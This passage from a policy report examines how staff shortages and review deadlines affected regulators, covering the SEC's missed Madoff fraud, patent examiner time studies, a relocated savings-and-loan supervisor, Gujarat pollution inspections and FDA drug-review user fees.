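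Two more complaints had little effect. An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million wrote in October 2005 that Madoff might be running "a highly sophisticated scheme on a massive scale". In December 2006 a "concerned citizen" accused Madoff of mixing a wealthy client's assets with his firm's money. In March 2008, nine months before Madoff confessed, the same person told the chairman's office that Madoff kept two sets of records.

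### One check, worked through

After the collapse, the inspector general's consultants did the checks that the examiners had not done. They began with trade confirmations that the New York examiners had collected in 2005. Madoff's firm had issued these to a feeder fund called Fairfield Sentry, and they listed the fund's holdings on 31 January 2005. The consultants reversed the trades of the previous few days to work out what Fairfield should have owned on 26 January. Its holdings in a sample of 14 large companies should have totaled 35,682,300 shares.

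They then asked DTC how many shares in those companies Madoff's firm had held that day. DTC reported 90,200 for the whole firm, but one client's paperwork showed almost 400 times as many. Most of the 90,200 shares probably belonged to the legitimate side of Madoff's business, so the true discrepancy was probably even larger.

The consultants also compared trading volumes. On 14 March 2005, statements for two funds run by another client, Kingate, showed trades in 1,643,600 shares of the software company Oracle. Madoff's firm had reported to Nasdaq that it traded only about 136,850 Oracle shares that day across all its business. For every stock in the sample, on each of the four days tested, the Kingate statements showed more shares traded than the firm had reported in total.

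Madoff could have replied that he traded and kept the shares in Europe. Examiners would then have needed help from foreign regulators, so the comparison would not have proved fraud by itself. But few American shares traded in Europe before New York opened, certainly not the hundreds of thousands a day in each company that he claimed. An examiner might also have learned nothing by picking one of the days when Fairfield's whole portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills, which institutions in several countries could hold.

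The options evidence was less clear. NASD required its members to report options positions of 200 contracts or more. In May 2006 the enforcement staff asked NASD about Madoff's positions on one date, and NASD found none. The NASD official involved could not remember the conversation when the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) questioned her, but the investigators inferred from an email that she had warned Suh that Madoff's London affiliate might hold the contracts, which would be an innocent explanation. One more request could have tested this, but the staff took no further steps.

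The consultants could not verify the options volume because their data were incomplete. They thought the Options Clearing Corporation, which settles trades in exchange-listed options, could have supplied what the examiners needed. They also noticed that Fairfield's 2005 confirmations from Madoff's firm recorded options trades, although Madoff had told the New York team that he stopped trading options in January 2004.

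Only the Commission, NASD, Nasdaq and the depository's parent company could see the trading records. The feeder funds and their auditors had no right to them. Even with much less information, several private firms had decided not to invest with Madoff, because his account of his trading made no sense to them.

### What the Commission was short of

A regulator can lack legal power, information, staff or expertise. The Commission had the legal power, and it could have got the information by asking for it. The remaining explanations for its failure to catch Madoff are a lack of staff, a lack of expertise, and causes that have little to do with either.

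Madoff's ties to the Commission made improper influence an obvious suspicion. He had sat on its advisory committees, and Eric Swanson, an official in the examinations office, had a relationship with Madoff's niece and later married her. Kotz's team searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. They found no sign that this relationship or any other connection with the family had affected the Commission's work, or that senior officials had interfered. On this evidence, the case would fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires action by the industry. Awe of Madoff is harder to rule out because it leaves no payments or instructions to find. The Washington Times (2009) reported criticism of a "culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite".

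The examinations office blamed limited resources. Its director pointed out that a few examiners covered many firms and usually worked on several matters at once. This could explain the delays, the team that never came back and the letter that nobody sent for fear of the work it would create. It does not explain the duplication well, because the Commission had enough people to examine Madoff twice at the same time and then investigate him. The steps it skipped were mostly letters and telephone calls.

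Markopolos blamed a lack of expertise. According to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*, he told Congress that perhaps one of the Commission's 3,500 employees understood the strategy, and that a team of lawyers sent to look at derivatives would not find a fraud. But Suh testified that two former traders helped her and both thought the strategy was ordinary. She also said that one of her managers suggested early on that they verify the transactions. So at least some of the staff understood options and knew what to check.

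The SEC's investigators lacked experience with fraud. Suh testified that they soon stopped worrying about false returns because they learned that Madoff sent his clients account statements and trade confirmations rather than figures for returns. But those documents came from Madoff himself, and someone who had investigated a Ponzi scheme before would have wanted to see the depository's records first.

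Incentives also mattered. The New York supervisor who kept his examiners away from the feeder funds apparently had much the same worry as the regulators in Leaver's model, who go easy on firms to avoid a protest. Alarming the funds could bring a lawsuit within weeks if Madoff turned out to be honest, whereas probably nobody would ever ask about a closed file. The fear of being sued is documented, but it is only a guess that the enforcement lawyers reasoned the same way.

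In *The SEC and the Madoff Scandal*, the law professor Langevoort (2009) links the shortage of resources to the failures of judgement. He considers incompetence, laziness and the "revolving door" between regulators and industry, but puts more weight on the agency's "relative poverty", which he says has political causes. He argues that this poverty produces habits of thought and action that lead the agency to miss too much and leave too much undone.

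His argument helps to explain why staff skipped even easy checks. People who have never had time to follow up every unanswered question may stop noticing such questions, and would not change overnight if their workload fell. The theory is hard to disprove because almost any omission can be attributed to habit. A fair test would be whether better-funded examiners with the same training verify more of what firms tell them. Nobody can run that test on the Madoff files, but the theory implies that hiring more staff would, on its own, improve examinations slowly.

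### The effect of an unfinished inquiry

BP had to wait for a permit at Macondo, but Madoff could carry on his business whether or not the Commission finished its work. The delays of six months in Washington and eight months in New York therefore gave him more time to take in money.

The inquiries also helped Madoff. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the Commission had examined his firm, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them. Without an examination, those investors would at least have known that nobody had checked the firm. Instead, they could mistake an examination that looked only for front-running, and never reached a formal conclusion, for evidence that the firm was legitimate.

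Madoff registered his advisory business with the Commission in 2006, which formally put it under the agency's supervision. The examiners responsible for investment advisers did not examine him before he confessed.

### Reforms after 2009

The Commission began to change before Kotz had finished his investigation. In February 2009 it hired a contractor to review how it handled tips, and in August it announced an Office of Market Intelligence to collect and rank the hundreds of thousands of tips the Commission received each year. More than 300 examination staff began training as certified fraud examiners.

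The consultants made 37 recommendations, and the examinations office accepted them all. Several answered specific failures in the Madoff case:

- Staff should assess tips within 30 days and start any resulting examination within 60, or explain the delay to the office's director.
- Where someone has alleged fraud, examiners should confirm a sample of trades or balances with an outside body.
- Managers should choose a team for its skills, and a team pulled away for urgent work should return and finish.
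- Half of the examination staff should hold a professional qualification within three years.

In the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, Congress entitled whistleblowers to between 10 and 30 percent of what the Commission collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The Commission had already received plenty of tips about Madoff, and Markopolos kept writing without a reward. But awards may attract insiders, whose direct knowledge would have answered Suh's objection that Markopolos was not one.

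Evidence on whether the reforms worked is indirect. One of the failures was that two offices examined Madoff without knowing about each other's work. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) tracks how well the agency's divisions communicate. Staff described "siloed communication" in 2013. By 2019 the Commission had set up working groups across divisions and met GAO's recommendations, yet in 2022 GAO estimated that fewer than half of employees thought information was adequately shared. The agency's 2024 staff survey showed improvement.

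None of this measures how many frauds examiners catch. Nobody can count the frauds examiners miss until the schemes collapse, and Madoff's lasted at least 16 years after the first complaint.

### Staffing in 2025 and 2026

The Commission's chairman, Paul Atkins, told lawmakers in June 2025 that its headcount had fallen from 5,000 to 4,200 in a year, according to MLex's *US SEC headcount dropped 16 percent over last year, Atkins says* (2025). GAO found that about 18 percent of employees left in the fiscal year to September 2025, most of them voluntarily, with incentives. In January 2026, the Commission had about 4,000 employees to oversee more than 30,000 entities, including 15,900 investment advisers.

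That is still more than the 3,500 Markopolos mentioned in 2009, so the loss of expertise may matter more than the total. Of 61 employees GAO interviewed, 33 said departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specialist skills with them. The sample was not representative, but voluntary departures do let the most employable staff leave first.

For fiscal 2027 the Commission asked for 3.8 percent more full-time employees, or 4,177, but an 11 percent smaller budget, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*. It requested $468.5 million for examinations, less than the year before. Madoff was a newly registered adviser for the last two years of his fraud. In an interview summarised in Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026), Jessica Magee, a securities defence lawyer, said that there were already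 more registered firms than staff could cover, and that newly registered advisers might wait longer for their first review.

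## Studies that measure the effect of less review time and fewer inspectors

Investigators examined the files of the Minerals Management Service because a well had blown out, and those of the Securities and Exchange Commission because a fraud had collapsed. Choosing cases by their outcome makes it hard to tell how much understaffing contributed. Suppose that 80 of 100 regulators are understaffed, and that each of the 100 has the same 5% chance of a disaster over the next decade. On average, five will have a disaster, and four of those five will be understaffed. Anyone who read only the five inquiry reports would blame understaffing, even though it did not affect the risk.

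Understaffed offices that muddle through also go unstudied, since nobody commissions a 450-page report on them. And the officials whom investigators question after a disaster have a reason to mention tight budgets, since a lack of money reflects less badly on them than a lack of curiosity. The debate about bad American patents had a similar weakness. It ran largely on anecdotes about a few notorious patents, as the law professors Frakes and Wasserman (2015) complained in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*

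Comparing well-staffed offices with badly staffed ones is not enough to measure the effect of staffing. Manela (2018), in slides discussing *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, points out that regulators may watch the riskiest banks most closely, which would make supervision appear to increase risk. A bad economy may also both raise risk and cut supervision. A fair test needs staffing or review time to change for reasons unrelated to the firms' riskiness. Researchers have found such changes in the US patent office's promotion rules and in the relocation of a bank supervisor, and they created one in India by assigning pollution inspections at random.

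### Patent examiners who lose time when promoted

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to an invention for a limited period. The US Patent and Trademark Office should grant one only if the invention is useful, new and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. Its examiners search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, for anything that already discloses the invention. An examiner can show that an invention is not new with a single earlier document that covers it. Showing that it is obvious takes longer, because the examiner usually has to find several documents that together cover the invention and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

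A patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours, spread over several years, reading an application, searching the prior art, writing up her objections and answering the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that the application meets the requirements, so she must grant the patent unless she can set out a reason to refuse. A grant needs almost no written justification. A hasty refusal does not close the file, because the applicant can reply and she must then respond. Granting is therefore the quickest way to finish when time runs out. Her work credits depend on finishing applications, and the office checks her output every two weeks.

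Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested whether examiners respond to time pressure. They used the fact that each promotion on the patent office's pay scale cuts the hours allowed for an application by roughly 10 to 15 percent, presumably because senior examiners are supposed to work faster. An examiner who rises from grade 7 to grade 14 gets about half the time for the same application.

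The researchers collected 1.4 million applications that the office had finished with by July 2012 and matched them to about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally hand out applications at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner should not start receiving better ones. The main analysis covers nearly 1.16 million applications and amounts to comparing each examiner with her own earlier self:

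chance of a grant = the examiner's usual leniency + the effect of the year + the effect of her grade

Another version adds the effect of her years of service. The table shows the hours allowed in a simple field (compound tools) and a complex one (artificial intelligence), along with the change in the grant rate. The grant rate averaged 68 percent overall.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate compared with grade 7 (percentage points) | Same, allowing for years of service |
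|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, signs some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Halving the time was therefore associated with a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate. Promotions change more than review time, so the study's value depends on how well it rules out other explanations. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and then drifted down while examiners stayed in the grade, whereas they would have climbed steadily if examiners had simply grown lax with age. From their ninth year in the top grade, examiners' grant rates were more than five points lower than when they reached it. Their pay kept rising during those years, so higher pay does not explain the jumps either.

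Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as the cause of the higher grant rates. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign some or all of their own decisions. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such freedom, but Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may have informally eased their oversight by then. Their best evidence against this explanation is that examiners relied less on obviousness, the most time-consuming objection. It made up about 45 percent of all objections on average, and its share fell by five points between grades 7 and 14, while the other kinds only levelled off. An examiner who had stopped caring would have no particular reason to drop the most time-consuming objections first.

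Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, they found 55 percent of the prior art listed in a patent, with applicants supplying the rest, and the examiners' share fell by five percentage points over the same promotions. The fall shrinks to two points after adjusting for years of service. The measure is also crude because it covers only applications that became patents.

To judge the quality of the extra patents, the researchers checked whether the same inventions had also won patents in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Among 172,103 American patents whose owners had also applied to both offices, those an examiner granted at grade 14 were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both than those the same examiner had granted at grade 7. The average success rate was 44 percent. If the success rate abroad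 falls as the number of American grants rises, the added patents are probably worse than the rest, although a foreign refusal does not prove that an American patent is invalid.

Frakes and Wasserman calculate that giving every examiner the review time of a grade 7 examiner would result in 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. Calling those patents mistakes assumes, as they openly state, that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average. Some refusals by unhurried examiners may be wrong, and the study does not measure wrongful refusals to compare with wrongful grants.

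More time also costs money or causes delay. With a fixed budget, the number of applications an office can process is

budget ÷ (hours per application × cost per hour)

If an office has $19 million a year to spend and each patent application takes 19 hours to review at $100 an hour, it can review 10,000 applications a year. Doubling the hours would cut that to 5,000 and add the other 5,000 to the backlog. Managers can see a backlog more easily than a bad patent, so they may set the hours too low. In 2008 the patent office described cutting its delays and backlog as its "biggest challenge".

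Courts can cancel a bad patent later. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that longer examination might not be worth paying for, because so few patents reach a court. Frakes and Wasserman reach the opposite conclusion in a rough calculation, estimating that longer examination would save more on lawsuits than it would add in salaries. Both arguments depend on someone being able to undo a mistake later at a bearable cost.

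### How money and backlogs affected patents

Frakes and Wasserman also looked at the patent office as a whole. A law that took effect in 1991 made it depend almost entirely on fees. Examination fees cover less than a third of what examinations cost, and the office makes up much of the difference from fees it collects only after granting a patent. Owners pay one when the patent issues and more if they renew it around the fourth, eighth and twelfth years. At the first renewal, owners renewed about 94 percent of semiconductor patents but only 62 percent of patents on amusement devices, so the office could expect to earn more from a semiconductor patent.

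If this influenced decisions, grant rates should have risen more after 1991 in fields where owners usually renew their patents. Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, compared the change in grant rates between groups of fields. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the fields equally, such as a general decline in the quality of applications. When one field's renewal rate was ten percentage points higher than another's, its grant rate rose by 5.9 points more. The grant rate for large companies rose by 6.4 points more than for small applicants, who pay half the fees.

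The office's need for money made a large difference. Frakes and Wasserman measured its finances by dividing its income from existing patents by the cost of the examinations waiting to be done. When this ratio improved by about a quarter, the gap between fields shrank by roughly half. Officials who simply wanted a bigger budget would have favoured lucrative patents in good years as well. The evidence for a link with financial strain is strongest in the comparison of large and small applicants. In the comparison of technical fields, the link is no longer statistically significant once the analysis also accounts for years when Congress diverted some of the office's fees.

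The backlog also gives the patent office a reason to grant applications. The office cannot refuse an application for good, because the applicant can pay to start again, so granting earlier reduces the number of repeat applications. When Frakes and Wasserman wrote their 2015 article, more than 600,000 applications were waiting, and nearly 40 percent of them were repeats.

One study used 4.7 million patent applications from about two decades to compare grant rates in fields where applicants often refile, such as software and genetics, with those in fields where they seldom do, such as furniture. In the early 1990s, when the patent office's finances were improving, grant rates in the two groups moved together. Its finances then deteriorated, and the backlog more than doubled in the second half of the decade. Between 1994 and 1995, the grant rate in the fields prone to refiling rose by about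 11 percentage points relative to the others, and by 2008 the gap had reached about 16 points.

Most of that gap opened in a single year, although the office's finances kept worsening for more than a decade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the office quickly reached the limit of the favouritism it would tolerate. A one-off event in the mid-1990s could also have caused this jump, so they checked separately for changes in patent law.

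The patent office seems to have responded to a shortage of resources with both delay and leniency. It kept hundreds of thousands of applicants waiting, and the backlog gave it a reason to approve more of the applications it did review, so a long backlog does not necessarily mean that a regulator is strict.

A shortage of resources may also affect how staff work after it ends. Frakes and Wasserman (2016) found that the year an examiner was hired had a lasting effect on how readily she granted patents, and that the differences between years matched the conditions new recruits had faced. This gives some support to Langevoort's argument about the Securities and Exchange Commission, that an underfunded agency develops habits that more money will not quickly change.

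In a 2023 proposal for The Hamilton Project, a policy research group, Frakes and Wasserman recommended raising examination fees, abolishing the fee for issuing a patent, limiting repeat applications, and giving examiners, especially senior ones, more time. The changes to fees and repeat applications address incentives that a larger staff would still face.

### A supervisor's office that moved to Dallas

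Patent examiners decide on applications already in front of them, but bank supervisors also influence what firms do next, because a bank that expects an inspection may avoid a risk it would otherwise take. The best test of this effect comes from savings and loan associations, American lenders that took deposits and specialised in home mortgages. By 1980 they held about half of the country's outstanding mortgages.

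Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, use the 1983 move of a supervisory office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas as a natural experiment because the move had nothing to do with the condition of the savings and loans it supervised. The office was one of twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks. It covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and had been in Little Rock since 1932. Texas had wanted it in Dallas since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until their influence weakened. The national board approved the move in 1983, citing Dallas's airport, and the office relocated that September.

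The relocation packages were poor and the notice was short. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including its chief, and most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Two field agents remained to watch almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles. The federal examiners, who checked the lenders' books for technical violations, did not leave in such numbers, but examinations per institution fell by 28 percent, and many became visits of less than a day. A government-wide staff reduction then slowed recruitment, and supervision stayed weak for about two years.

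Congress had recently allowed savings institutions into commercial property and construction lending, which few of their managers understood. Kandrac and Schlusche measured the share of each lender's assets in these riskier property investments from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. They studied only federally chartered institutions, which followed the same rules everywhere. Before the move, the share had been rising at a similar pace inside and outside the district. Afterward, it rose by about five percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, or 3.5 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and differences between lenders. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded seven points. The lenders had so little capital that even modest defaults on the extra loans could have made many of them insolvent.

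They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster than lenders elsewhere. Their reported capital, the cushion that protects depositors, rose slightly as a share of assets, which made them appear to be getting safer. But the increase came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which accounting rules let them count as capital. Without these items, the ratio fell by about one percentage point.

Texas had an oil and property boom in those years, so the researchers had to rule out the economy as the cause. They compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which had equally little oil but a different supervisor, and the Arkansas lenders still took more risk. Texan lenders reacted no more strongly than the others in the district. The most persuasive comparison is with ordinary commercial banks of similar size in the same places, which could make the same kinds of loan but answered to other supervisors.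 Those banks showed no such change.

In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign. The visiting staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, and risk-taking in the district stopped growing. They had no prior knowledge of the lenders, which suggests that the mere presence of competent outsiders affects risk-taking.

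The effect on failures is less certain. Kandrac and Schlusche used lenders outside the district to estimate how much risky loans and weak capital raised the odds of failure, then applied those estimates to the extra risk inside the district. This gave about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund, but they call the calculation naive. They also found that failed lenders in the district were about three times as likely as failed lenders elsewhere to have been short of the required capital a year earlier. Keeping insolvent lenders open tends to make their eventual closure more expensive.

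*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusions. Its main weakness is that it relies on one event in one of twelve districts. The division involved lost three-quarters of its staff, so the results show what happens when supervision nearly stops but provide little evidence about a regulator that has lost a tenth of its people.

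Evidence on smaller differences in supervision is mixed. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the largest banks in a region, which receive more attention from supervisors, with similar banks just below them in size. The more closely watched banks held safer loans and were no less profitable. But 2014 research by Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Kandrac and Schlusche, found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient they were.

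### Extra pollution inspections in Gujarat

The patent and savings studies suggest that regulators need more time and people, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that extra inspections can achieve little if the regulator sends them to the wrong places. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution control board on a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants to bring it up to the prescribed minimum, and required the board to assign the extra visits at random.

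In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues found that the chosen plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, a success by the measures that agencies usually report. But the board was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the permitted level, and the chosen plants complied only slightly better than the others.

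The explanation is that inspectors had already been concentrating on the plants the board expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Suppose that 10 plants out of 100 cause most of the pollution and already get frequent visits. If the agency adds 100 visits and assigns them at random, only about ten will go to those plants. The other 90 or so will mostly find small violations that carry small penalties. In the experiment, the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as the average inspection elsewhere, because a smaller share of those inspections reached extreme polluters.

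Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of the board's decisions and simulate other ways of using its inspectors. In the simulations, visits the board chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though that figure depends on the model as well as the experiment. The board chose well despite poor information about each plant's emissions, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

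This suggests that hiring alone may not be enough. A new inspector who knows nothing about the plants would choose among them little better than the lottery did, and an agency can report twice as many visits to legislators while the worst offenders continue as before. But the board could not choose where the experiment's extra visits went. An agency could send new inspectors wherever its experienced staff thought best, though another visit to a known offender that it already inspects often may achieve little. The finding is stronger evidence against rigid inspection quotas than against larger budgets.

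One of the Minerals Management Service's failings was that two Gulf offices skipped yearly inspections of low-risk facilities. If those offices judged the risks as well as the Gujarat board did, this may have been a sensible use of too few inspectors. But without the results of the operators' own checks, they had no way to find out if they had misjudged the risks.

### From patents and factories to a few large firms

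These studies suggest that understaffing does harm even outside the disasters that investigators study. Time pressure made patent examiners more lenient in thousands of ordinary decisions that nobody investigated, and savings institutions took more risks when they lost their supervisors. The Gujarat experiment indicates that a regulator's knowledge of where to look can matter more than the number of visits it makes. None of the three studies measures wrongful refusals, so they don't show whether a shortage also makes regulators turn down safe products.

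The patent result depends heavily on the presumption in the applicant's favour. If a licensing law required the applicant to prove its product is safe, an overworked reviewer would find it easiest to ask for more data or leave the file in the queue, as happened at the Environmental Protection Agency's chemicals office after 2016. The examiner studies therefore support predicting hasty approval only where the law, or a deadline, favours the applicant.

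The patent office received an average of about 259,000 applications a year between 1983 and 2010, and almost none made the news. By contrast, a body that licensed a handful of very large firms might make a few dozen decisions a year, each after a long argument with people it would meet again. Those firms could protest loudly. Leaver's model describes this pressure, which hardly affects an individual patent examiner. A wrong decision would also be harder to undo if the harm came before a court could act.

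The savings institutions are a closer match in one respect, because the Little Rock office was small and a decision about where people should work destroyed its capacity within months. It recovered partly by borrowing people from its sister offices. A specialised licensing body might have no sister offices, and a few large firms would notice at once if its best people left. On the other hand, two agents might have coped with five institutions, though they could not cope with almost 500.

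With five firms, reviewers would also gain little from choosing which to visit, but they would still have to choose which claims to test. The Gujarat result suggests that they would need good information from inside the firms to choose well. Of these bodies, the Food and Drug Administration is the most similar to a regulator that licenses large firms, because its applicants are often big companies and a new medicine can't be sold until the agency approves it.

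## The Food and Drug Administration: backlogs, deadlines and AI medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Between 1938 and 1962, a company only had to show that a new drug was safe and notify the agency before selling it. Since 1962, it has also had to show that the drug works and wait for FDA approval before selling it. Under that rule, a shortage of reviewers should cause delays, as it did at the Environmental Protection Agency's chemicals office after 2016.

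*PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, FDA's own history by Woodcock and Junod, describes complaints in universities, the press and Congress in the 1970s and 1980s about a "drug lag", meaning that patients in other countries got new medicines sooner than Americans. In 1987 the median time from application to approval was 29 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008). A few years later FDA estimated that each month of delay cost the manufacturer $10 million.

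FDA blamed a lack of reviewers, and it was certainly short of money. More than once it warned employees in writing of possible layoffs. But Woodcock and Junod also describe poor management. A review division might take years to get to an application, work on it for a while, and then put it aside until another group had finished its part. Companies sent in unfinished applications, with blank pages for the results of trials still under way, because they expected FDA to be slow and could use the wait to complete them. The backlog therefore encouraged bad applications, which made the backlog longer. One official recalled that a messy application could easily take six or seven years.

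### Why FDA preferred to wait

FDA's most celebrated decision came in the early 1960s, when one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in Europe and Canada. After that, Woodcock and Junod write, it became a truism that FDA "was rewarded only when it was cautious".

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, attributes this sort of caution to an agency's concern for its reputation. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) argue in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the FDA wants to protect its long-run reputation for reliable expertise. A refusal puts that reputation at much less risk than an approval, because it often just sends the work back to the company. People injured by an approved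 drug are also easier to identify than those who died waiting for a good one.

This looks like the opposite of Leaver's model, in which regulators who fear a firm's protest are too generous. The two accounts differ mainly in which mistakes become public. In Leaver's model nobody finds out about a wrongly generous decision, whereas the approval of a dangerous drug can become front-page news. Regulators who worry about their reputation can be expected to avoid whichever mistake the public is more likely to notice.

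AIDS made delay much more noticeable. In the 1980s protesters carried tombstones to FDA's headquarters and lay on the ground pretending to be dead. They were willing to take risks with an unproven drug, and they could say exactly how waiting was harming them. FDA approved AIDS treatments quickly, which fits the reputation theory. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the subject, finds that FDA usually follows its committees of outside experts, and that when it departs from their advice it is usually being more cautious than they were. That also fits the theory, though FDA's staff may simply have found problems that the committees missed. People who reviewed drugs in those years told Woodcock and Junod that critics had always exaggerated FDA's indifference to new treatments, since the 1962 law required more complicated trials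 and new statistical methods that everyone had to learn.

### The 1992 user-fee law

One way to pay for more reviewers was to charge the drug companies. FDA had rejected this idea since the 1950s. In 1983 its officials warned that fees would make the agency "very dependent" on the money and that companies would expect more influence once they were paying. Senator Ted Kennedy feared that FDA would become beholden to the industry. The companies objected too, partly because they thought the Treasury would keep the money to reduce the federal debt.

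Gerald Mossinghoff, who ran the drug manufacturers' association, helped to break the deadlock. He had come from the patent office, which lived on fees. His members would pay reasonable fees if the money came on top of FDA's existing budget, went only to reviewing drugs, and formed part of a long-term commitment to improve the process. BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade group, gives a similar account of the terms. Congress put them into the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which worked as follows:

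1. Companies paid a fee for each application, about $100,000 in 1993, and annual fees for each factory and each product. Each kind of fee was to bring in a third of the total.
2. FDA spent most of the money on hiring reviewers. It could collect the fees only if Congress kept the agency's ordinary funding at or above its earlier level, after inflation.
3. In return, FDA promised to decide on time. By 1997 it was to finish 90 percent of standard reviews within 12 months and 90 percent of priority reviews, for drugs that promised a significant advance, within six.
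4. The law expired after five years, so Congress and the industry could look at FDA's record before renewing it.

The FDA insisted that it had promised a decision, which could be a refusal. The application fee was small compared with the cost of delay. If a month's delay cost a company $10 million, getting the decision about seven hours sooner would cover a $100,000 application fee, although companies also paid annual fees.

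The table combines Congressional Research Service figures on staff in FDA's human drugs programme and on how long approved drugs had waited. The first row pairs staff numbers for 1992 with waiting times for 1993.

| Year | Staff | Share of staff paid from fees | Median months to approval, priority drugs | Median months to approval, standard drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | 2,390 | 0% | 20.5 | 26.9 |
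| 1995 | 2,573 | 11% | 7.9 | 18.7 |
| 1998 | 2,429 | 19% | 6.4 | 12.0 |
| 2001 | 2,535 | 28% | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 2004 | 2,949 | 33% | 6.0 | 12.9 |

Hiring alone does not convincingly explain the faster approvals, although FDA attributes them to the extra staff. By 1998 the wait for a standard drug had fallen by more than half, but the programme had only 39 more people than in 1992, because fees paid for 470 staff while the number Congress paid for had dropped by 431. FDA may have moved people to new drug reviews from the programme's other work, and critics did complain that reviews of generic drugs suffered. The deadlines, new project managers and more complete applications probably helped too.

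Shortages still caused delay under the new system. In 2002 the median wait for a priority drug jumped to 19.1 months, and the FDA blamed an "imbalance between resources and workload". But it approved only 11 priority drugs that year, so a few slow cases could have changed the median substantially.

Over a longer period, Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, found that median review time fell from 26.6 months between 1980 and the 1992 law to 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. Some of that fall has little to do with staffing, because the share of new drugs with some special status or faster route rose from about half in the first period to nearly three-quarters in the last. The 2012 law also let drugs qualify for faster treatment without evidence that they were better than existing ones.

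### Approvals just before the deadline

Reviewers facing a deadline may approve drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer. In March 2008 Carpenter, the medical student Evan James Zucker and the professor of medicine Jerry Avorn published a test of this in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times for all new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to see how the timing changed once the FDA had deadlines. Drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

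The FDA pointed out mistakes in Carpenter's data. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but said that the FDA's records had "missed a whole bunch". He then published corrected figures, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports. The figures cover black-box warnings and complete withdrawals for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005.

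| | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures, July 2008 | 15% (of 88 drugs) | 5% (of 226 drugs) |

The gap remained after the correction. But these percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the four or five disputed warnings make up a good part of the evidence.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues looked more closely at timing, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs, the deadline fell in the sixth month of review. A drug still under review then was about eight times as likely to be approved as in the fourth month, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Approvals showed no such peak before 1992. The drop after the deadline makes sense because a late drug no longer counted towards the FDA's annual target, so the agency gained little by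 hurrying it.

Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs at the end of a review, when FDA must decide what to tell doctors on the label and how to manage known risks. They argue that an agency that cares about its reputation would accept this trade-off because a missed deadline is visible to everyone and quickly leads to a loss of fee income, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

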